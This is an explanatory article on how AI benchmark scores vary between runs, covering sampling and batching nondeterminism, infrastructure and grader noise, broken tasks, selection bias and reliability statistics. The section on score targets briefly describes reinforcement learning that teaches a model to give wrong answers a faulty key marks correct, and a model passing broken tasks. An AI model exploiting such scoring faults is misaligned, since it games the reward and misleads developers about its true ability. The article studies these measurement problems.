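# Optimising AI models against benchmarks whose results vary between runs

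## What a benchmark score measures when runs differ

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare finished models, to choose between versions of a system during development, and to supply the reward when they train a model further. Many benchmarks give a different score when the same system is tested twice, because a language model normally picks its words by sampling from a probability distribution, so a second attempt at a question can produce a different answer. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents (language models with software that lets them edit files and run commands) ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. They warn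 that published improvements of 2 or 3 points may reflect only this variation between runs.

### Items, runs and scores

An item is one question or task of a benchmark, together with its scoring method, such as an answer key, a set of automated tests, or a second model that acts as judge. A run is one pass of a system over all the items, with one attempt at each. If every attempt counts as right or wrong, the score of a run is the share of items that the system solved. This score estimates pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the items. The score can differ between runs of the same system, while its pass@1 stays the same. It is easy to confuse the score with pass@1 because most researchers, as Bjarnason and colleagues complain, attempt each task once and report the result as pass@1.

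Developers often compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model's parameters saved at intervals during training. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that scores on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, spread over 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of models with one billion parameters. Some of that spread may reflect real differences in performance, since each checkpoint is a slightly different model, but a developer with one score per checkpoint cannot tell how much.

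### Run noise and item noise

Suppose a system solves an item with probability p on any one attempt. The attempt scores 1 or 0, with a variance of p(1 − p). This variance is zero for an item the system always or never solves, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 for an item it solves half the time. The average of p(1 − p) over all items is the average within-item variance. Within-item variance causes run noise, which is the variation in the benchmark score when the same system attempts the same items again.

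A benchmark also contains only some of the items that its makers could have written. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. Another draw, equally suitable, would have produced another score, even for a system that never varies its answers. This is item noise, and it comes from the spread of success rates between easy and hard items. By the law of total variance, a standard theorem of probability, the two contributions add. For N items with one attempt at each:

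variance of the mean score = (variance of item success rates + average within-item variance) / N

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the same decomposition and calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise.

Take a benchmark of 500 items on which a system performs as follows.

| Number of items | Success rate on one attempt | Within-item variance |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 0 |
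| 200 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

The mean is (200 + 100) / 500, or 60%. The average within-item variance is 200 × 0.25 / 500 = 0.10, so run noise has a standard deviation of √(0.10 / 500), or 1.41 points. The variance of the success rates is the mean of their squares less the square of their mean, or (200 × 1 + 200 × 0.25) / 500 − 0.36 = 0.14. Item noise has a standard deviation of √(0.14 / 500), or 1.67 points. The variances add, so the total standard deviation is √(0.24 / 500), or 2.19 points, rather than the 3.08 points given by adding the two standard deviations. Across reruns of the same 500 items, roughly two in three scores will fall between 58.6% and 61.4%.

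Devstral-2, a coding model from Mistral, behaves much like this invented system. Bjarnason and colleagues ran it ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and measured a mean score of 63.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points and a range of 61.8% to 65.0%. Solving the formula for the average within-item variance gives about 0.06, compared with 0.10 in the example, so Devstral-2 has fewer tasks that it passes in about half of its runs.

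For right-or-wrong items, the total variance depends only on the mean. At a mean of 60% it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, however the successes are spread across items, and only the split between run noise and item noise can change. If the 200 half-solved items in the example became 100 that the system always solves and 100 that it never solves, the mean would stay at 60%, run noise would vanish and item noise would rise to 2.19 points. Real benchmarks differ in this split even when their scores are equal. *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, and the questions differed a good deal from one another. On a task about spotting invalid arguments, the models were less consistent on each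 question, and the questions differed less.

A steady score can therefore be a poor guide to performance on new items. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate a computer, GPT-6 Astra attempted the same 50 tasks five times. It solved 42 of them in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none, and its score had a standard deviation of only 1.8 points between runs. But the formula gives item noise of about 4.6 points for those success rates, because 50 tasks are a small sample of everything people do on computers. By contrast, *AgentLens* (2026) tested a coding benchmark with a model deliberately chosen for being mid-range, which passed 15 of 32 test points every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

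Which noise belongs in the error bar depends on what the score is for. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular items in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all items of that kind. Run noise affects both, but noise from the choice of items affects only generalized accuracy. Wang remarks that benchmark accuracy suits a driving-theory test with public questions, where the aim is to know those questions. For most benchmarks, people care about the underlying ability.

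When two systems attempt the same items and the analyst takes the difference item by item (a paired comparison), much of the item noise cancels because the hard items are mostly hard for both. Wang found across many benchmarks that run noise is typically the larger part of what remains. For a developer choosing between two similar versions of one system, the 1.41 points of run noise in the example therefore usually matter more than the 1.67 points of item noise.

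Both kinds of noise shrink as N grows. In *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-language models, the developers ran each model three times per benchmark. The standard deviation between runs reached 4.2 points on one long-document benchmark and averaged 0.2 points or less on the largest ones. The same averaging makes the score on a whole benchmark vary less than the scores on its individual items. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents have to make programs run faster, the agents' scores varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on an individual task but by 0.6 to 3.9 on the whole benchmark.

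The formula assumes that items are independent draws, but some benchmarks contain families of related items, such as one mathematics problem in many languages. For MGSM, which has such families, Miller calculated a standard error of 1.62 points after allowing for them and 0.86 without. The formula also assumes that, within a run, luck on one item is independent of luck on the others. A server fault that spoils half a run breaks that assumption, and the score then varies more than one would expect from the item results.

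When items vary independently between runs, item-by-item results give a much better estimate of run noise than total scores do. Wang simulated 100 coin-toss items over five runs and estimated the noise both from the five totals and from the variance within each item. The estimate from totals had about 500 times the variance of the item-level estimate.

### Variation that belongs to the system

Run noise makes a benchmark score less precise, but it also reflects how unreliable the system is. The system in the example fails half the time on 200 of its items, so a user who brings it one such task has a 50% chance of failure. A hundred runs would estimate that rate more precisely without making the system more reliable.

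Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For an item with success rate p they are 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k, and the benchmark figure is the average over items. In the 500-item example, pass@1 is 60%, pass@5 is 78.8% and pass^5 is 41.3%. The gap between the two measures reflects within-item variance. At k = 2 it is exactly twice the average within-item variance, or 20 points in this example. Bjarnason and colleagues report a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1% for Devstral-2. For DeepSWE-preview, a smaller coding model with a pass@1 of 34.4%, the figures were 52.9% and 15.5%. A team that can check answers and retry may care about pass@k, while pass^k is the relevant measure for a team whose agent acts unattended.

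Two systems can also have the same best score but differ in their other runs. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software, the models Opus and Qwen both had a best score of 0.80 in three runs, but one of Qwen's other runs scored 0.10.

The usual way to reduce variation between runs is to lower the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, but this changes the system being tested. Miller advises against doing it just to steady a score. He shows that on a true-or-false benchmark whose success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a temperature of zero makes every item a near-certain success or failure, which triples the variance between items from 1/12 to 1/4. The average score may also change. With one of the two agent frameworks that Bjarnason and colleagues used, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks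 at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

### Faults that recur on every run

Averaging over runs reduces random variation, because lucky and unlucky attempts offset each other, but it does not correct a scoring error that recurs in every run. Suppose the answer key is wrong for ten of the 100 items in the example that the system "never solves", and the system in fact answers all ten correctly every time. Its true success rate is 62%, but the benchmark will show 60% on average however many runs are made, and extra runs will make that wrong figure look more certain.

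*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) distinguishes random sources of variation from fixed ones. The effects of items, prompt wordings and repeated attempts are random draws, and they shrink as an evaluator collects more of each. The scoring method is a fixed choice, so its effect shrinks only if the evaluator varies the method. Otherwise, the evaluator should report how much the result depends on it.

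Repeated runs help show where to look, but they cannot settle what is wrong. *SaaS-Bench* reports that the model Doubao scored 0.10 on the same expense task in all three runs, and takes this as a sign of a deterministic failure. That may well be right, but the scores would be the same whether the model could not do the task or the marking rule rejected its correct answer, so somebody has to read the attempts to find out which happened. The same doubt applies to the six tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved in *cua-speedrun*. When the researchers switched to a different interface for input and output, only five tasks stayed unsolved in all five runs, so the model could solve at least one of the six.

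### When the score becomes a target

Most of this error is tolerable for someone who only wants to know how good a system is. Random error makes the score imprecise but doesn't bias it, and reporting a standard deviation shows how imprecise it is. A persistent fault does bias the score, but nobody is trying to increase that bias. Selecting or training models on the score is different, because both favour whatever raised it, which can be error as easily as ability. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) lists this problem among the standing objections to benchmarks as Goodhart's law, which he interprets as a caution against putting competitive pressure on a statistical measurement.

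In selection, a developer scores several candidates (prompts, checkpoints or whole systems) on a selection set, the items that decide which candidate to keep. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the arithmetic for the simplest case, in which the measured score is the true value plus independent noise and both follow a normal distribution. A candidate's expected true lead over the average candidate is its measured lead multiplied by

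variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of noise).

Suppose the candidates' true success rates on the 500 items average 60% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and run noise has a standard deviation of 1.41 points. The variances are 1 and 2, so true differences between candidates account for one third of the variance in scores. A candidate that scores 63% therefore has an expected true rate of 61%. Choosing it was still sensible because it is probably better than the average candidate, but two of its three points of lead are luck. This upward bias in a winner's score is called the winner's curse.

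More runs on the selection set reduce that luck, but the chosen candidate may still happen to suit those particular items. Careful evaluators therefore keep a held-out set of items that they never use for training or selection. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured a selected checkpoint's gain over a reference checkpoint twice, first on the items used to select it and then on unseen items. Subtracting the second gain from the first gives the amount by which the selection items overstated the improvement.

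The score used to select a prompt or checkpoint can overstate its performance by a large margin. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), a study of automatic prompt revision, reports an average held-out gain of about 61% of the gain on the validation items, although this figure is rough because the test sets were small and the study used a single random seed. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), which describes practical lessons from reinforcement learning, the developers picked checkpoints using 36 questions. With that few questions, a score near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 16 points either way. When they measured again on 500 questions, their peak scores fell by 7 to 11 points, though the version that had looked best in its family still ranked first.

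In reinforcement learning, each attempt's score becomes a reward, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned it. Training therefore reinforces an attempt that passed by luck as much as one that passed on merit. Luck varies from one attempt to the next, but a persistent fault in the benchmark skews rewards in the same direction throughout training. If the system in the example learns to give the ten wrong answers that the faulty key marks as correct, its measured score rises from 60% to 62% while its true success rate falls from 62% to 60%.

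Gao and colleagues saw a similar reversal in experiments where a large "gold" model stood in for human judgement and smaller models that imitated it supplied the reward. As optimisation went on, the gold score rose and then fell. Under their simple noise model, the true value should keep rising with the measured one, only more slowly. They conclude that either the noise did not fit the model's assumptions or something other than noise was involved.

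## Finding where the variation comes from

An attempt at a benchmark item passes through several stages. A server computes how likely each next word is, a sampler picks one, an agent may act on the text inside a virtual machine, and a grader marks the result. A small change at any stage can turn a pass into a fail. Some changes come from the system under test and others from the equipment around it, so a developer needs to know the source of the variation before deciding how to handle it.

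### Sampling temperature

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible token a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities and samples a token from them. At temperature zero the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time.

In practice, setting the temperature to zero does not remove the variation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in two agent frameworks, both at each model's recommended temperature and at zero. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between the best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across the twelve combinations, including the six at temperature zero. In the simpler framework, the standard deviation between runs was higher at temperature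 zero than at the recommended temperature for Qwen3-32B (1.2 points compared with 0.7) and Devstral-2 (1.6 compared with 1.1), and was 1.0 at both temperatures for DeepSWE-preview. The increases may be chance, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, but there is no sign that temperature zero made the scores steadier.

### Arithmetic that depends on other requests

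*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) explains why a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Computers keep a limited number of significant digits and round after each addition. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250 instead of 1253.4. The total therefore depends on the order of the additions. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Adding the same eight numbers in random orders produced 102 different totals.

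A common explanation is that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this for the computation that produces token scores. Multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time. The order of additions changes for a different reason:

1. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
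2. The GPU's low-level routines, called kernels, divide up the work according to the batch size. In a large batch, one core can do all the additions for a given request. In a small batch some cores would stand idle, so the kernel splits each sum between several cores and then combines their subtotals.
3. Splitting a sum changes the order of its additions, which changes the rounding and shifts the token scores slightly.
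4. If two tokens have almost equal scores, that shift can change which one comes top, and the model writes a different token.
5. Each later token depends on the text so far, so the two answers can move further apart.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were identical in all 1,000 runs. At the next token, the runs split, with 992 giving his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

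Batch-invariant kernels remove this effect by adding the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. For attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones, ordinary kernels split the stored entries into as many equal parts as will keep the cores busy. Batch-invariant kernels fix the size of the parts instead, so 1,000 entries always become three parts of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

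Batch-invariant inference is slower. On a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard serving software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, another serving program, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead there at about 34%. The slowdown can be larger when only some requests need identical results. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one such request forced its whole batch through the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%.

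Caching can change the arithmetic even when a server handles one request at a time. Many servers store their work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way, which changes how many tokens the next computation covers. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied this effect by sending requests one at a time, so that batching could not vary. It notes that SGLang's published speed tests had the cache switched off, so the reported slowdown from determinism does not account for caching. It also cites a study in which benchmark scores differed by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed.

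Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, measured how much batching affects benchmark verdicts, the pass or fail marks on individual items. They ran Qwen3-8B on 200 mathematics problems at temperature zero, twice with 64 requests in progress at once and twice with one request at a time. Verdicts changed between runs on 16 problems with 64 requests and on 4 with one, while the number of changed answers fell from 25 to 5. The 64-request comparison gave verdict-change rates of 7.5%, 8.0% and 4.5% on three occasions, so the true reduction may be less than fourfold. Xu and colleagues used a hosted service and could not control how it combined their requests with those of other customers, which may explain the four verdict changes that remained with one request at a time.

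Batching most often changes the verdict on items near the boundary between success and failure. On a separate set of 1,163 problems, which Xu and colleagues had enriched with such items, 18.9% of verdicts changed between single attempts at temperature zero.

### Changes behind a hosted model

A developer who uses a model through a company's API (the interface programs use to send requests to the model) cannot inspect the batches or the kernels. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) found occasional differences across thousands of requests to OpenAI's API, even with fixed random seeds, concentrated at a small number of token positions. It also notes that the same openly available model has performed differently at different providers. Possible reasons include differences in the template that wraps the prompt, the numerical precision of the model's parameters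 and the serving software.

A provider could change any of these, or the model itself, without changing the model's name. Unlike ordinary run noise, such a change would shift all later scores together. Suppose a developer tested the current version of a system in June and a new version in July. If the provider made an update between the two dates, its effect would look like a gain or loss for the new version, and ten more runs in July would not reveal the mistake. Alternating runs of the two versions over the same days guards against this.

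### Agents that diverge early

In agent benchmarks, a small difference in wording can lead to a different action, which returns different information and causes further differences. Bjarnason and colleagues recorded the first token at which pairs of runs on the same task diverged. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler framework, the median was token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were token 9 and token 32. At both temperatures, runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

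In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a class in Django, a web framework. The runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched only one file, on the assumption that it was the right one, and later inserted the method in a place that broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more, because an early difference has more steps in which to grow.

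### Memory limits, time limits and networks

The computer an agent runs on can also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes how the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, failed to match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the containers, the isolated environments where the agent works. Anthropic's system killed any container that exceeded the task's recommended memory, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system tolerated short overruns.

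Anthropic then kept the model, agent software and tasks the same and tried six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommendations to no limit.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Effect on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as recommended | 5.8% | Starting point |
| Three times the recommendation | 2.1% | Within the noise (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | About 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

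Raising the memory limit to as much as three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes in attempts that would have failed anyway. Raising it further let agents solve tasks in ways that were impossible with less memory. For example, on a task about fitting a Bayesian network, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, but a model that writes the mathematics from scratch can still succeed. The memory limit therefore affects which skills lead to a high score, as well as how often runs crash.

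The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each. Five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Time limits, network bandwidth and the number of simultaneous jobs can also affect scores. Anthropic's staff also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because the API responds more slowly in heavy traffic, but they did not measure this.

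Infrastructure problems sometimes stop an agent from starting a task. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini because of such problems. The 23 missing tasks are 4.6% of the benchmark, so the score on the full set could lie anywhere within a range of 4.6 points, even without variation between runs.

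### Flaky tests and unstable graders

A grader can also give different verdicts on the same work. Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on unchanged code. *AgentAssay* (2026) cites research finding that 2–16% of test failures in large software projects are flaky. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) lists three environmental causes from earlier studies: network availability, the computing power the test gets, and the versions of other software packages it downloads.

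Some benchmark maintainers now bundle everything a test needs so that grading works without a network. This removes one source of noise, but if they include only the packages that their reference solution uses, a correct solution that needs another package could fail every time. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* therefore tries offline grading on alternative solutions that the tests had already accepted.

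Some graders are language models, with the same sampling and batching noise as the system they mark. *SaaS-Bench* uses one for outputs that fixed rules cannot check, such as the quality of a report. Each task must pass every check to count as solved, so one unstable verdict can change the task's result. *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026) gives an idea of how large this noise can be, although its models were labelling software tests rather than grading answers. When they labelled the same tests three times, the share of labels that differed between repetitions ranged from 0% to 25%, depending on the model, dataset and prompt.

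### Isolating one source

To find the source of the noise, a developer can run the same system twice under ordinary conditions and count the verdicts that differ between the runs. The developer then changes one layer, keeping everything else fixed, makes another pair of runs and compares the two counts.

Counting the verdicts that change between runs shows more of the variation than comparing total scores, because changes in opposite directions cancel in the total. In one comparison by Xu and colleagues, an unchanged model's second pass failed nine problems it had solved the first time and solved six it had failed. Fifteen verdicts changed, but the score fell by only three problems out of 200, or 1.5 percentage points.

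The count also gives an estimate of run noise. Two attempts at an item with success rate p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the within-item variance. If a share d of N verdicts changes between two runs, and items vary independently, then:

standard deviation of run noise ≈ √(d / 2N)

For the 200 mathematics problems, 16 changed verdicts imply run noise of 1.41 points and 4 imply 0.71, so cutting the changes to a quarter halves the noise. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026), two runs with the same setup on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, gave different verdicts on 16%, 20% and 12% of tasks for three models. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, those rates would give run noise of 1.1 to 1.4 points, in line with what Bjarnason and colleagues measured.

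Agreement between two runs does not prove that a task is stable. If a system solves a task half the time, two runs will still agree on it half the time. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* repeated its analysis on only those tasks where two runs agreed and described their outcomes as deterministic, but this filter keeps about half of the tasks that the system solves half the time.

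It is cheapest to begin at the end of the process, since grading old answers again needs no new work from the agent.

| Suspected source | Keep fixed | Vary or repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Tests or model grader | The saved answers | Grade them again |
| Machine or network | The saved actions or program changes | Replay them in fresh containers |
| Batching | The prompts, at temperature zero | Send many requests at once, then one at a time |
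| Sampling | The serving setup and the environment | Use the normal temperature, then zero |
| Changes at the provider | The whole system and its items | Repeat the run on different days |

The developer should record the average score as well as the changed verdicts, because a new memory limit may raise every score without changing the noise, and a different temperature may alter the agent's ability.

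The variation caused by each source need not add up to the total, because any one source can send an agent down a different path and leave little for the others to change. Removing sampling randomness did not make the results of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested consistent, and this may be because batching and the environment were still enough to make the runs diverge. A developer who removes one source and sees no improvement therefore cannot conclude that that source was harmless.

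### What to remove and what to average over

Developers should remove noise that comes from outside the system under test. *SaaS-Bench* restores its software to the same initial state before every task, and locks the software versions, configuration files and starting data. Plenty of variation remained even so: the best score in three attempts was on average about 8 points higher than the score for one attempt. Developers should also repair or drop flaky tests, and rerun attempts that crashed for reasons unrelated to the agent. They need to decide the rule for reruns before seeing any scores. Otherwise they may be tempted to call a favoured candidate's failures infrastructure errors, or to excuse an agent whose own choices made it run out of memory.

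Memory and time limits should be fixed and published, because averaging over several settings would mix different tests. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate, higher limit at which the container stops. The two should be close enough that scores differ only by noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met that condition. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points until evaluators report and match these settings.

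Sampling noise is different because users will experience it too. For similar reasons, *AgentAssay* argues that testers should accommodate an agent's variation rather than suppress it as a defect. Developers should test at the temperature users will have, and usually with the same batching, and average over repeated runs. Batch-invariant kernels are still useful for reproducing a particular failure. Outside evaluators have little control over daily changes in a hosted service, so Anthropic suggests spreading runs over different times of day and several days.

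### Fixed seeds

A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the randomness of sampling. Repeating an answer exactly also requires deterministic kernels and batch-invariant serving. With all three in place and an identical environment, the benchmark will give the same score every time.

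That score is still only one draw from the possible scores. In the 500-item example with a pass@1 of 60%, one seed might give 62% on every rerun and another 59%, so rerunning the first seed would never correct its two-point error. Temperature zero with batch-invariant kernels has a similar weakness. Qwen3-32B would take the same path on the Django task each time, and so always pass or always fail, but a trivial change to the prompt might make it take the other path.

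Using the same seed for two systems does not make their comparison fair. If their prompts differ, their token probabilities differ from the first step, and the same random numbers can produce completely different answers. A fixed seed is useful for tracing a bug, but estimating performance requires averaging scores over several seeds. Reporting only the best of many seeds tends to overstate performance because the best score is partly luck.

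### Broken tasks that repeated runs miss

SWE-bench Pro also contains broken tasks, which counting changed verdicts would largely miss. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents then investigated those tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review looked closely at the tasks that the filter had passed, so there may be more broken tasks.

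There were four main kinds of fault. Some tests required implementation details that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected many working solutions. Other tests checked too little and accepted incomplete work. Some instructions left out requirements that the hidden tests enforced, and others pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. These faults persist across runs, so more runs would not correct the score. OpenAI retracted its earlier recommendation that developers adopt the benchmark.

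The best pass rate on the public tasks had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That is about 587 passes, but only 531 tasks are sound by the agent-assisted count, so the top model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Tests that checked too little cannot explain all of these passes, because they were the main fault in only 4.1% of tasks (about 30) in the first review and 9.4% (about 69) in the second. The model passed the other broken tasks despite tests that were too strict or instructions that were incomplete or misleading. It may have inferred the missing details from the surrounding code, guessed them, or remembered the original solution from its training data, all of which count equally towards the score.

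## Testing how reliable the benchmark is

Before optimising against a benchmark, a developer should measure how much the results vary between runs of an unchanged system. The basic test is to run the system several times on every item and save each answer and verdict. The saved verdicts show how far to trust a single score and whether the benchmark can distinguish between versions as similar as those the developer will compare.

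### Three measures from repeated runs

The standard deviation of the total scores shows how far one run is likely to fall from the system's average, but a few runs give a poor estimate of it. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval from three runs is about 0.5 to 6 times the measured standard deviation. With ten runs, it is about 0.7 to 1.8 times. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark meant to reflect how companies use agents in production, reports an overall margin of ±1.83 for three runs of its best configuration and concludes that its rankings are reproducible. Three runs of one configuration are weak evidence for this, because other configurations may vary more.

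Verdicts on individual items give a steadier estimate. For an item that the system solves in c of m runs, an unbiased estimate of the within-item variance is c(m − c) / (m(m − 1)). The average over all items gives both the run noise and the share of verdicts that change between two runs, which is 20% in the 500-item example. The share of items whose verdict changes at least once in a series grows with the number of runs and reaches almost 40% after ten runs in the example.

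The intraclass correlation is the between-item variance divided by the total variance. In the example it is 0.14 / 0.24, or 0.58. It equals the correlation between two attempts at the same items. A value of 1 means every item gets the same verdict every time, and 0 means all items have the same success rate, so an earlier result on an item does not help to predict the next one. To estimate the between-item variance from m runs, the developer should take the variance of the item averages and subtract the within-item variance divided by m, because chance makes those averages vary more than the true success rates do.

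### What the intraclass correlation leaves out

A benchmark can have a high intraclass correlation and still be poor at telling systems apart. Suppose its makers add 250 items that every system solves and 250 that no system solves. Suppose also that a better version of the system solves the 200 uncertain items 60% of the time instead of 50%.

| | Original 500 items | Expanded to 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
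| Intraclass correlation | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Verdicts that change between two runs | 20% | 10% |
| Standard deviation between runs | 1.41 points | 0.71 points |
| Average score of the current version | 60% | 55% |
| Average score of the better version | 64% | 57% |
| Lead divided by standard deviation | 2.8 | 2.8 |

All three reliability measures improve, but the lead shrinks as much as the noise does, so the better version is no easier to recognise.

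In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) propose reporting the intraclass correlation beside accuracy. They tested two models with web search on GAIA, a set of questions that call for reasoning and tools, and ran 64 attempts at each question. The last column below is calculated from the variances they report.

| GAIA level | Model | Accuracy | Intraclass correlation | Within-item variance |
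|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.08 |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.05 |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 0.06 |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 0.06 |
| 3 (hardest) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.04 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.09 |

On Level 3, GPT-5's within-item variance was about twice GPT-4o's. Two attempts at the same question would get different verdicts about 19% of the time for GPT-5, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. Mustahsan and colleagues nevertheless interpret the rise in intraclass correlation, from 0.304 for GPT-4o to 0.629 for GPT-5, as a gain in consistency. GPT-4o had a low intraclass correlation because it failed nearly every question, which left even less variation between questions than within them.

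They also advise developers to trust an accuracy gain only if the intraclass correlation improves too. Their results on FRAMES, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, are a counterexample. Across eight model set-ups on 50 of its questions, the correlation ranged from 0.496 to 0.735. GPT-5 with search had the lowest correlation but the highest accuracy, 77.3%, compared with 63.5% for GPT-4o with search. With 64 attempts per question, variation between runs accounts for only about 0.7 points of noise in that 14-point difference, so it cannot explain the gain.

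The correlation is more useful for comparing two systems with equal accuracy on the same items, because their total variances are then equal. At 73% accuracy, for example, a correlation of 0.66 means that 13% of verdicts change between two runs, and a correlation of 0.30 means that 28% do.

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend 8 to 16 attempts per question for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning, because their estimates kept falling as they added attempts. For GPT-4o on Level 3, the estimate was 0.43 with two attempts, 0.38 with four and 0.34 with eight. Much of this decline comes from their formula, which does not subtract the chance variation in the question averages. That omission alone would produce estimates of about 0.48, 0.40 and 0.35. With the correction, estimates from few attempts would still be imprecise but should not be consistently too high.

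### Comparing noise with differences between models

A measure of whether a benchmark can tell models apart has to include the differences between models. Heineman and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), use a signal-to-noise ratio:

signal = (highest model score − lowest model score) / mean score of the models

noise = standard deviation of one model's scores over its last training checkpoints / mean of those scores

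Trivial and impossible items shrink both the range of scores and the standard deviation, so they do not raise this ratio.

The study covered 30 benchmarks and 465 models, though the count in its abstract is 375. Developers often train a small model on each of several bodies of text, then train a large model on the text that gave the best result. To test this shortcut, Heineman and colleagues used 25 bodies of text and measured how often two small models ranked in the same order as the corresponding models with one billion parameters, which they call decision accuracy. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio accounted for 63% of the variance in decision accuracy, while signal alone and noise alone were poor predictors. When smaller models were used to forecast a large model's score, noise alone accounted for 43% of the variance in the forecast errors.

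Noise in this study means variation between checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 more models with different starting parameters or data orders, and found that this variation was a good stand-in for those other kinds of training randomness. It does not measure run noise, which is how much one fixed agent's scores vary when it repeats a benchmark, so the standard deviation between runs is a better measure for agent developers. The signal-to-noise ratio also depends on which models are included. Signal is the full range of their scores, so one very weak model can produce a high ratio on a benchmark that cannot separate the two best versions.

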